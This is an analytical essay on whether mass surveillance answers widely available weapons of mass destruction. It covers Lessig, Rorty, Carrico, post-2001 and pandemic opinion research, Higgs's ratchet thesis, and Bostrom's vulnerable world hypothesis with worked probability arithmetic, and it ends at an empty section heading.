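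Another student suggested that if a society cannot defend itself against an attack, it should give people fewer reasons to attack. Lessig adopted the idea and drew a comparison with the music industry, which had fought its own customers over file-sharing and could not stop the copying. He argued that when nobody can control the supply of destructive devices, the right response is to reduce the demand for them. He thought the United States was doing the opposite, and that its "unilateral cowboyism" would produce generations of people seeking revenge.

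This approach requires no surveillance, and it was closer to public opinion in 2001 than Lessig's pessimism suggests. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that about 55 per cent of Americans thought their country bore some or a lot of responsibility for the hatred that led to the attacks.

The comparison with music is imperfect. Legal streaming services later reduced piracy by selling listeners what they wanted at a low price, but a government cannot always offer an attacker anything comparable. Lessig admitted that "crazies" cannot be reasoned with, and hoped that fewer people would become crazy. Carrico's *Technology and Terror* defended him by arguing that fanatics are a manageable minority in any culture, and become dangerous when they exploit legitimate grievances to recruit armies.

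That describes a movement like al-Qaeda well, but Joy feared people who would not need an army. If a million people have access to a weapon and one in 100,000 would use it, there are ten potential attackers. Reforms that halve the proportion leave five. That would greatly reduce the danger from car bombs but would help much less against a plague, which one attacker could start. Nick Bostrom later stressed this weakness. It is also hard to think of a foreign policy that would have dissuaded Aum Shinrikyo, or Bruce Ivins if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters. And grievances take years to redress, while officials have to decide what to do the morning after an attack.

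### Rorty on officials, agencies and public anger

Writing about that morning, Rorty argued that the officials responsible for preventing the next attack compete with politicians to propose ever more "outrageous measures". The security agencies already know what they want, and Rorty suspected that the Patriot Act and its British counterpart began with someone asking them which restrictions they found most inconvenient. The public then accepts the result out of rage, because people react differently to suffering caused by other people. Rorty thought that if an earthquake killed hundreds of thousands around the Pacific, governments would claim only temporary and local emergency powers.

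In this account, officials' incentives are enough to produce a dictatorship, even if nobody wants one. An official who fails to stop an attack may lose their career, while an unnecessary power mostly harms people they will never meet. Rorty called Attorney General John Ashcroft "thoroughly sinister" but did not think the Bush administration was full of secret fascists. He feared that after several more attacks, especially nuclear ones, the courts would lose their independence, the press would stop reporting protests, and the rule of law would end almost by accident. A fairly benevolent despotism would follow, run by a security elite that gradually became hereditary.

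Rorty's account of the officials fits 2001 well. The Justice Department had a long bill ready about a week after the hijackings, which would have been difficult if it had not already had a list of powers it wanted. His account of the public fits less well, since 250 towns and cities had passed resolutions against the Patriot Act, as he noted, and Congress had already closed Total Information Awareness when he wrote. He also warned that suitcase-sized nuclear weapons might be on sale within a year or two, but none is publicly known to have gone on sale. The courts and the press have survived, but this does not refute his worst predictions, because he tied them to attacks of that kind.

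Rorty proposed ending the culture of government secrecy. He wanted citizens to demand that governments publish the facts about their weapons of mass destruction, along with their plans for responding if another state or a group like al-Qaeda used such weapons. He also wanted new international laws to settle when a government may act against terrorists abroad. He claimed only that these measures would make it "slightly harder" for demagogues to argue that the latest attack justified whatever they liked.

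If the plans had been published, members of Congress could have compared them with the bill they were considering in October 2001. Publication would not guarantee a good plan, since the agencies could have asked for the same powers in calmer times. Rorty thought disclosure would hardly help terrorists, which is plausible for a list of emergency legal powers but less plausible for details of where a government would send its troops and medicines.

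Two readers of the London Review of Books raised objections that still matter. Peter Connolly complained that Rorty had denounced the Patriot Act without mentioning any of its provisions, some of which simply let the FBI and the CIA talk to each other. The complaint is fair, because Rorty's explanation applies equally to sensible and bad powers. An agency may ask for a power after an attack because it had needed that power and lacked it.

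Gerald Lang criticised Rorty's comparison of a terrorist attack with an earthquake. He took Rorty to be arguing that if a natural disaster would not justify changing a country's institutions, neither would the aim of preventing a terrorist attack. Lang wrote that this was like concluding that because there is no point crying over spilt milk, there is no point in trying not to spill it. He partly misread the essay, since Rorty was comparing how governments behave after disasters and did not say that prevention was useless. But Lang did find a gap in the argument, because terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can be deterred or arrested. A government that takes new powers after an attack but not after an earthquake may be responding to that difference.

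### Carrico's middle course

Carrico read the two essays together later that month and added the claim that leaving a technology to the market has the same result as banning it, because both policies abandon it to "the least scrupulous, least deliberative, least accountable forces on offer". Carrico's alternative was "Regulation between Relinquishment and Resignation".

The two policies differ more than this suggests. Unlike a criminal working under a ban, a company that sells laboratory equipment has customers, insurers and a registered address, and people it harms can sue it. Carrico was more convincing in denying that the course of a technology is inevitable, since laws, social norms, markets and physical limits all affect how fast it develops and who gets it.

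Carrico's column praised "rigorous oversight" but proposed no particular rule. It did not say who should need a licence, which materials suppliers should control or what an inspector could demand to see. Any such rule would need someone to watch for violations. That monitoring could be limited to licensed laboratories and their suppliers, who expect to be checked. But Carrico also accepted that dangerous devices might come from obscure laboratories using cheap materials and published techniques. If so, monitoring only licensed laboratories would miss them, and a regulator would have the same reason to look everywhere that Joy's inspectors would have had.

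Like Lessig, Carrico proposed reducing the discontent that makes people want such weapons, by fighting poverty, spreading education and building accountable governments. These are good aims, but they would take decades. Carrico also warned that attempting total control, as with Total Information Awareness, would increase the discontent. He gave no evidence for this in the column, though it is reasonable where police watch one community much more closely than others.

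Carrico says both essays pointed to the futility of trying to police these technologies perfectly, which is true of Lessig's. Rorty did not argue that harsh measures would fail. He wrote that sending hit squads abroad or overthrowing governments might prove to be the only way to prevent some attacks, but he worried about what such measures would do to democracy even if they worked.

### What Americans would accept after the attacks

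In the months after September 2001, most Americans did not want the government to monitor everyone. For *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (2005), Huddy, Feldman and colleagues interviewed 1,549 adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002. Although 86 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, only 31 per cent would let the government monitor the telephone calls and emails of ordinary Americans, while 56 per cent accepted a national identity card. The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed another 1,488 people between November 2001 and January 2002. Michigan State University reports that 66 per cent of them opposed monitoring of calls and emails, and that 77 per cent opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant.

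Pollsters got a different result when they asked a vaguer question. In KFF's *Survey on Civil Liberties* (2001), a vast majority of Americans were willing to give up "some" liberties to fight terrorism. People seem more willing to give up unspecified liberties than to let someone read their email.

The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk around the time of these interviews. Public rage cannot explain that decision, because the public did not know about it and would probably have opposed it. Officials acting in secret did not need the last step in Rorty's argument, which strengthens his case against secrecy.

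Fear was also a poor predictor of support for monitoring. Huddy and colleagues separated perceived threat, meaning mainly how concerned people were about another attack on the country, from anxiety, meaning how often they felt scared or worried. With other characteristics held constant, people near the top of the threat scale were 16 percentage points more likely to support monitoring than people near the bottom. The difference for anxiety was 7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anxious people were also less willing than others to support military action.

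Trust in the government mattered as well. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but that those who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security. *Negative Liberty* (Davis, 2007) estimates the combined effect from a survey that asked people to choose between the two on a series of issues. Those who felt no threat and never trusted the government were predicted to choose liberty 67 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 50 per cent for those who felt threatened and always trusted it. Among people with little trust, the level of threat made almost no difference. A government that misleads the public after an attack may therefore lose the support it needs for new powers.

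### Anger, fear and the pandemic

These surveys show which attitudes go together but cannot prove that one causes another. Someone who already favours a strong state may also be quicker to see threats. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who is prompted to think about terrorism.

*An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven “Shifts to the Right”* (Eadeh and Lambert, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes the method. In the first experiment, some participants read about a terrorist attack and others about food intolerance, and everyone then rated a politician who favoured either a military or a diplomatic response. In another, participants wrote about what made them angry or afraid about terrorism, or about something unrelated. Anger was the main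 emotion behind the shift towards conservative views, which affected opinions on terrorism but not on abortion or big business.

This supports Rorty's emphasis on rage, but it gives less support to his prediction that the public would accept a general decline of democracy, since angry participants did not change their minds about everything else. The experiments also tested support for military action more directly than support for surveillance. *Angry at the Unjust, Scared of the Powerful* comes closer to testing support for surveillance. In its two experiments, anger was a primary reason for supporting both defensive measures against terrorists and attacks on them. Huddy and colleagues asked about fear and worry but not anger, so some of what they measured as perceived threat may have been anger.

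The COVID-19 pandemic is a problem for the rest of Rorty's explanation, because people gave up liberties on a large scale without a human enemy to be angry at. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) combined about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries with experiments, and found that greater concern about health made people more willing to sacrifice rights. In the 2020 working-paper version, an increase of one standard deviation in health concerns, roughly the step from an average person to someone more worried than five-sixths of the population, raised this willingness by 68 to 83 per cent of the gap between the average Chinese and the average American citizen. The answers reflected more than stated opinion, since they matched people's demand for contact-tracing apps.

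One difference between an infectious disease and Rorty's earthquake may explain the result. A virus is still spreading when the government responds, so knowing who has met whom could help to stop it, whereas the earthquake is already over and there is nobody to track. People may accept surveillance when it seems likely to protect them, whether or not anyone is to blame. But in every country, people with less money or education, or from disadvantaged racial groups, were less willing to give up rights than more advantaged people. They may have had more reason to expect officials to use the new powers against them.

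Another experiment gives some support to Rorty's remedy of openness. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues studied 8,206 people in five Western democracies and told some of them how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those who were told became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them permanently, but their support for democratic procedures in general did not increase.

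Across the whole literature, terrorism changes attitudes only a little. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt 2022) combined 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. The average correlation with political conservatism, a category that included preferring security to civil liberties, was 0.13, so terrorism accounts for less than 2 per cent (0.13 squared) of the differences between people. The effects were larger in studies from the United States and Israel, in studies of Islamist attacks, and in surveys taken at a single moment. American surveys from late 2001 have all of these features, so they probably overstate how the public would react elsewhere.

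### Higgs and the ratchet

Even a brief change of opinion could matter if the powers it produces are permanent. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government had grown in this way. In a war or depression, people demand action, and officials prefer methods that hide the cost from voters. When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of its new powers but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. By then the new agencies have staff and clients, courts have approved what they do, and people are used to them. Higgs called this a ratchet, after a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. For example, employers still deduct income tax from Americans' wages under a system Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War.

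Some temporary surveillance powers have become permanent too. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in November 1974, the British Parliament passed a temporary anti-terrorism law within days. It kept renewing or replacing the law for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent one in 2000. In the United States, Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary sections permanent.

Americans became less willing to give up civil liberties for security after 2001, so public opinion did not behave like a ratchet. *One Year Later, Concern for Civil Liberty Rising* (Carlson, 2002) reports that in January 2002, 47 per cent of Americans wanted the government to take all steps necessary against terrorism, even if their basic civil liberties were violated. By September, Gallup found that the figure had fallen to 33 per cent. Davis attributes the recovery of support for civil liberties to declining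 trust in the government, since people still felt threatened. A review of Davis's book published by the Independent Institute puts that trust at about 30 per cent by late 2004. The recovery in Davis's own surveys was modest, however, with the share of people who chose liberty on most questions rising from 61 per cent in the first survey to 65 per cent in 2004.

Some surveillance powers have also been cut back. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme against civil rights and radical groups. Davis recalls it as an earlier case of officials restricting liberty in the name of national security. The programme's exposure helped lead to the 1978 law that required the government to seek court orders for intelligence wiretaps. Congress later ended the bulk collection of telephone records and let Section 215's broad powers and Section 702 lapse. England and Wales closed their COVID-19 contact-tracing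 app in 2023.

Higgs expected a partial retreat after every crisis, so none of this refutes him. It does show that the retreat can be large, usually after someone has exposed a programme or Congress has had to vote on it again. The thesis is also difficult to test, because nobody knows how much surveillance there would be without the crises. Computers have made storing and searching records far cheaper since 2001, and governments would probably have taken some advantage of that even without them.

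### When nobody knows who the attacker is

A quick turn to surveillance may also be a sensible response to ignorance. Michael Ignatieff made part of this case in *Liberty and Armageddon*, a chapter of *The Lesser Evil* (2004). A government can deter another state by threatening to retaliate, and can often deter a separatist movement, because retaliation would hurt the people the movement claims to represent. Loners and cults are harder to deter because they have nobody to protect. If they obtained weapons of mass destruction, the police might stop 99 attacks and still fail disastrously at the next. Ignatieff thought democracies had always survived terrorism, but that against these weapons "we could lose".

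Most of the measures Ignatieff proposed in response targeted chokepoints. He wanted governments to check the people who handle dangerous germs, inspect cargo and control the trade in weapons materials. He thought scientists should decide which results to withhold from publication, and should withhold only those that posed an imminent, practical danger. He also accepted preventive detention and pre-emptive war as possible lesser evils, which goes far beyond surveillance. But he agreed with Rorty that strengthening secret government was the wrong response, and wanted courts, legislatures and the press to test every new power in the open. He complained that legislatures had already given the police unnecessary powers.

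The argument for wider surveillance is strongest in the first weeks after an attack. In September 2001 officials did not know whether more attackers were waiting, and someone mailed the first anthrax letters a week later. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a second attack will kill 3,000 people within a month, and that emergency surveillance would stop one such attack in five. It would save 60 lives on average, and many people would accept a month of intrusion for that. If the monthly chance later falls to one in a thousand, the same surveillance saves fewer than one life a month, but the intrusion stays the same.

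This reasoning justifies a temporary power with an early expiry date. It also depends on surveillance being able to find attackers, and the bulk telephone records almost never led to any. The officials who know most about whether the danger has passed would be blamed for relaxing surveillance too soon, so they are badly placed to decide when to stop it.

The surveys don't establish whether the public was being reasonable or irrational. Support for monitoring rose much more with people's estimate of the threat than with how frightened they felt, and it depended on whether they trusted the people who would do the monitoring. Threat and trust are sensible things to consider, although respondents may have overestimated the threat.

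### The worry restated in 2026

Bray and Jonas, in *Democratization of Danger* (2026), apply the argument of 2004 to drones and gene editing. They think the most dangerous response to individuals with these tools would be a "knee-jerk overswing" towards centralised control. Their opening example is Skyler Philippi, whom federal agents arrested in November 2024 as he prepared to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electrical substation in Nashville. This is an odd example of a new kind of threat, because the FBI had followed the plot through informants and undercover agents, much as it would have followed a car bomb plot.

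Bray and Jonas find the history of dynamite reassuring because free societies responded to widely available explosives by regulating the ingredients and improving their detective work, without becoming police states. This is true over the long run, but it leaves out an overreaction. After anarchists bombed several American cities in 1919, the Justice Department arrested thousands of suspected radicals, many without warrants, and deported hundreds. Public opinion turned against the raids within months, so the episode supports Bray and Jonas's warning more than their reassurance.

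Like Rorty, they want communities to debate and test their options before a crisis. They also propose sensors, which Rorty did not. These would work like smoke detectors, listening for drone rotors or sampling the air for germs, and would send an alert without recording who was nearby. This would be far less intrusive than monitoring telephones. But BioWatch's air samplers produced about one false alarm a month for years, and a network of microphones could record conversations if its operators changed the software.

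Bray and Jonas also want organisations to compare their records without revealing them unless there is a match. If one customer bought a large quantity of a dangerous chemical and also rented a truck, the system would alert an official. Jonas founded and runs Senzing, which sells software for matching such records, though he also serves on the board of EPIC, a privacy group. The encryption might hide innocent customers' names, but the system would still have to check every customer, including farmers who buy fertiliser and rent trucks to carry it. The idea resembles Total Information Awareness, but they propose more safeguards than Poindexter did, including local consent, independent oversight, expiry dates and a right for people to know that the system has flagged them. The last would be difficult to keep because it would also warn a real attacker.

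## Nick Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance

Lessig thought mass surveillance would fail against the weapons Joy had described, and Rorty feared what it would do to democracy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether some future technology could make it necessary anyway. He considered a system that would watch every person on Earth at all times, which went beyond the inspections of laboratories, factories and companies that Joy had wanted.

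### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

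In his main example, "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the easy method secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the knowledge further. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. After the first cities burned, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic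 one law and order collapse completely.

The physics in this story is imaginary, so the story shows only what would follow from such a discovery. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) describes a danger that might be possible under the real laws of chemistry. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated with an inert oxide. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but his example suggests that a catastrophe could seem absurd until somebody understood the science, and then be trivial to cause.

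Nielsen argues that such a disaster could be easy to cause even if it has never happened by chance. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise that way, but a scientist who understands a material can search for the dangerous ones. The argument doesn't show that Earth has an equivalent of the magnesium desert, and the nearest known candidate is an engineered germ.

### The hypothesis and its three conditions

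The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose the act.
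- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states think their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In a population of 8 billion, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance, and he thought the danger of a smaller catastrophe might be enough.

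Easy nukes are one of four kinds of vulnerability in the paper. A technology might also give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or give millions of people a reason to take small actions that are ruinous in total, as in a much worse form of global warming. Or an experiment might destroy the world by accident. Watching individuals matters most against easy nukes and engineered plagues. Surveillance may increase the danger of war between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens.

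Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that it provides one reason for surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Other reasons might outweigh it, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance. Readers often miss these qualifications, partly because the summary at the front of the paper states bluntly that a general ability to cope with inventions that democratise mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

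### The case against the alternatives

Bostrom argues for surveillance by eliminating the alternatives, as Joy did for relinquishment. He considers relinquishing all technological development unrealistic because it would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, and if it succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He supports narrower restraint, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth making nuclear bombs easier to build. But such restraint cannot prevent discoveries whose dangers nobody foresees.

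Bostrom thinks changing people's motives is just as unpromising. If one person could destroy civilisation, reformers would have to reduce the number of willing people to zero. Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for glass and batteries. Censorship delays the danger only until somebody else makes the same discovery, and the threat of prison does not deter a person who is ready to die.

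The two remaining measures are preventive policing and global governance. The policing would have to be good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a seriously illegal act. Governance would have to be global because attackers could work from any country that declined to watch its citizens. Bostrom accepts that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its people because its constitution protected their privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community". For the purposes of the hypothesis, it would even be enough for one dominant superpower to impose the system on everyone else.

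Bostrom rules out the alternatives more thoroughly than Joy does, but he rejects each one because it would not be enough on its own. Surveillance would not be enough on its own either, since it cannot stop two governments from going to war. Bostrom partly recognises this. He suggests starting with limited steps, including background checks for some laboratory staff, better tracking of equipment, and restricting made-to-order DNA to a few closely monitored companies. He warns that these would cover only some of the possible dangers.

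### The freedom tag

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the program sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or armed police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

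The system would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces and names until an investigator needed them. Other programs and people would monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use such a system. The tag would also end the long dispute over encryption, because officials who could see everyone's screen would not need to decrypt anything.

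Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion, or about 1.2 per cent of that year's world GDP of roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The claim holds only if GDP is adjusted for purchasing power, which values output in poor countries more highly because prices there are lower. On that measure, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the cost was 0.8 per cent. Market rates seem the better choice for cameras and computer chips, which countries buy at world prices. World GDP at market rates has since grown to around $120 trillion, partly through inflation, so $140 a head would now come to just under 1 per cent.

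The $140 is an illustration rather than an estimate of what the tags would cost, and it would be a much heavier burden in poorer countries. Where annual output is $1,000 per person, it would take 14 per cent of that output. Bostrom's expectation that the price would fall is better supported. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of surveilling large populations.

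### The chance that at least one person attacks

Suppose that *N* people are able to carry out an attack and that each, independently, has a probability *p* of doing so. The chance that none of them attacks is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand capable people and about 63 per cent with a million. With 8 billion, an attack is practically certain, and the expected number of attackers is 8,000. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual.

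Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, adds time to the calculation. If *E* people or groups can end civilisation and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, civilisation survives for *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). It has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. As a rough guide to how many people might one day have the skill, Sotos counted about 180,000 who had each authored at least five scientific publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

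*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of the 180,000 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If an attack also needed a great deal of money, and only 2,755 people or organisations had enough, the median would rise to 251 years. But if just one of those 2,755 had a 15 per cent chance per year, it would fall to 4.2 years, and almost all the risk would come from that one actor.

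These results depend on assumed probabilities that nobody has measured. Publishing papers on genetics is also very different from being able to make and spread a plague, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer artificial organisms. The formula also treats *p* as known, which makes disaster look more certain than it is. If there is an even chance that nobody with the necessary skill would ever want to use it, the chance of survival stays at 50 per cent or more, however many people acquire the skill.

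### False alarms and missed plotters

Suppose that a detector watches all 8 billion people, catches 99 per cent of the 8,000 plotters, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 7,920 plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To reach that ratio, the detector would have to make a tenth as many false alarms.

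Under the freedom tag, an officer would first look at the pictures behind each flag, so most of the 8 million would face questions rather than prison. At ten minutes each, about 167,000 officers could review them all in one eight-hour shift. A world government could manage that workload, even every day. But if the error rate applied daily, an ordinary person could expect a false alarm about once every three years.

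The 80 plotters whom the detector missed are a worse problem. If each could destroy one city, the world would suffer terribly but civilisation would probably survive, but if any one of them could kill everyone, the detector would have failed. It would have to catch more than 99.9875 per cent of plotters to bring the expected number missed below one.

The surveillance system would also have to recognise a plot. Programmers can train software to spot someone assembling a familiar kind of bomb, but by definition nobody has seen a new black ball in use. A person wiring a battery to a piece of metal between two panes of glass would look like a hobbyist. The operators could add the method to the list of suspicious acts if it were already public, but not if its inventor had told no one.

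### Why stopping half of the attackers achieves so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only about 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, or therefore how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. He suggests treating each order of magnitude for that number as about equally likely.

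The estimate comes from a short calculation. Let *R* be the number of people who would attack and *M* the number needed for devastation, which occurs if *R* is at least *M*. If the logarithm of *M* is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of *k* orders of magnitude, halving *R* lowers the probability of devastation by log₁₀(2)/*k*, or about 0.30/*k*. This is 10 percentage points for a range of three orders of magnitude and 5 for a range of six.

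This assumes that every attacker succeeds, that attackers neither help nor hinder one another, and that *R* lies within the range both before and after the halving. The even spread represents ignorance and is not based on evidence. The results are also in percentage points, which equal Bostrom's percentages only if devastation was initially certain. If the risk started at 50 per cent, a reduction of 5 points would remove a tenth of it.

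The calculation depends only on how many attackers remain. Surveillance that stops half of all plotters therefore provides no more protection than a social reform that persuades half of them to give up. Mediocre surveillance fails for the same reason as Lessig's proposal to reduce the demand for destruction.

The table uses Bostrom's own guesses about how many people one attacker could kill to show how effective surveillance would have to be. He considers a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone roughly equally likely. The table starts with 8,000 would-be attackers, adds up the deaths caused by those surveillance doesn't stop, and counts how many of the five guesses lead to at least 1.2 billion deaths.

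| Share of plotters stopped | Attackers left | Guesses that lead to devastation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 5 of 5 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 5 of 5 |
| 90% | 800 | 4 of 5 |
| 99% | 80 | 3 of 5 |
| 99.9% | 8 | 2 of 5 |

Stopping half of the plotters would not help here, because the remaining 4,000 would be more than enough to cause devastation under all five guesses. A detector that stopped 99 per cent would prevent devastation under two of them. Persuasion is unlikely ever to produce so large a benefit, so Bostrom has some reason to prefer policing to reform.

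The same arithmetic weakens his case against partial measures. If controls on materials stopped 90 per cent of plotters, and ordinary detective work stopped 90 per cent of the rest, 80 would remain, the same number as with the 99 per cent detector. This holds only if the two measures fail independently, and a careful plotter might evade both. Controls on materials would also do nothing if the ingredients were glass and batteries. But for weapons that need scarce ingredients, several imperfect measures could match a very good surveillance system without making everyone wear a camera.

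### How many people want mass death

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) questions the argument's premises, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of surveillance, and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. One doubtful premise is that enough people want to cause a catastrophe. Most terrorists have a political aim and a community they claim to fight for, and a plague that killed everyone would serve neither. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and may have trouble finding competent partners.

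Bostrom replies that any large population contains a few people who will do almost anything. These include extortionists, people with delusions, people seeking revenge and people who want to see what would happen. Criminals have already disabled city services by hacking and demanded money to restore them, though he concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. He also points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he adds that the first successful attack would give others the idea.

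If one person in a billion were willing to attack, instead of one in a million, there would be eight attackers in the world before any surveillance began, the same as in the last row of the table. Uncertainty about motives could therefore change the number of attackers as much as a 99.9 per cent detector would. But even eight attackers would devastate civilisation under two of Bostrom's five guesses.

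The number of *capable* people may also be small at first. Bostrom observes that a new technology might for several years require special equipment and training in a particular kind of laboratory. During that time, screening job applicants at those laboratories could meaningfully reduce the risk of misuse, and it would affect only people who had chosen to apply.

### The risk of lasting tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges the disadvantages of surveillance but says little about them because he considers them well known. Surveillance could protect a despotic government from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people cautious and conventional. A world government could also be a single point of failure. If a bad ideology or a narrow interest group captured it, no rival country would be left to show that people could live differently.

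Two recent papers suggest that democratic government offers limited protection against surveillance. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how the surveillance practices of authoritarian and democratic states are converging, and cites a European Parliament report on democratic governments that used spyware against their own citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that several American police departments have worked with private companies on systems to predict crime. Both practices fall far short of the freedom tag, but they fit Bostrom's suggestion that a society might drift towards total surveillance one convenience at a time, without any great shock.

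Bostrom argues that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, which is true only if the extra risk is small enough. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of a technology that would devastate civilisation without surveillance, and that surveillance would prevent the devastation in two cases out of five, as the 99 per cent detector does in the table. Surveillance then lowers the risk of devastation by 4 percentage points. If it raises the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny by more than that, and such a tyranny would be about as bad as devastation, the world is better off without surveillance. Nobody can estimate either change in risk with any confidence.

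Better design might reduce the risk. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system could operate, and showing each official only what a decision requires. Nielsen calls for research into "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic threats while protecting liberty at least as well as today. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done with all they know. He also observes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there are obvious improvements to try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes using AI programs as monitors and wiping their memories so that they retain nothing about innocent people.

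These ideas would make it harder for officials to browse through private lives, but they do less to control what the system searches for. A monitor with no memory can still report everyone who attends a protest if the people in charge add protests to its instructions. Nielsen's comparison with Apple is also too reassuring, as he partly concedes when he notes that Apple has no power of life and death over him. Nobody could leave a worldwide system the way a customer can leave Apple.

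### Surveillance that creates its own enemies

Oppression might also turn more people into attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment written for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation, and that expanding surveillance and policing could radicalise more, even if the authorities meant well. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising their followers.

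A novel can illustrate this idea but cannot show how often it happens. The effect is also modest under Bostrom's calculation. If halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by 0.30/*k*, doubling it raises the risk by the same amount, as long as the number stays within the range. A system that stopped 99 per cent of plotters but doubled their number would still let far fewer succeed than no surveillance would. The objection is much stronger against weak surveillance. A system that stopped half of all plotters but doubled their number would take away everyone's privacy without reducing the number who succeed.

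### The argument for building the system early

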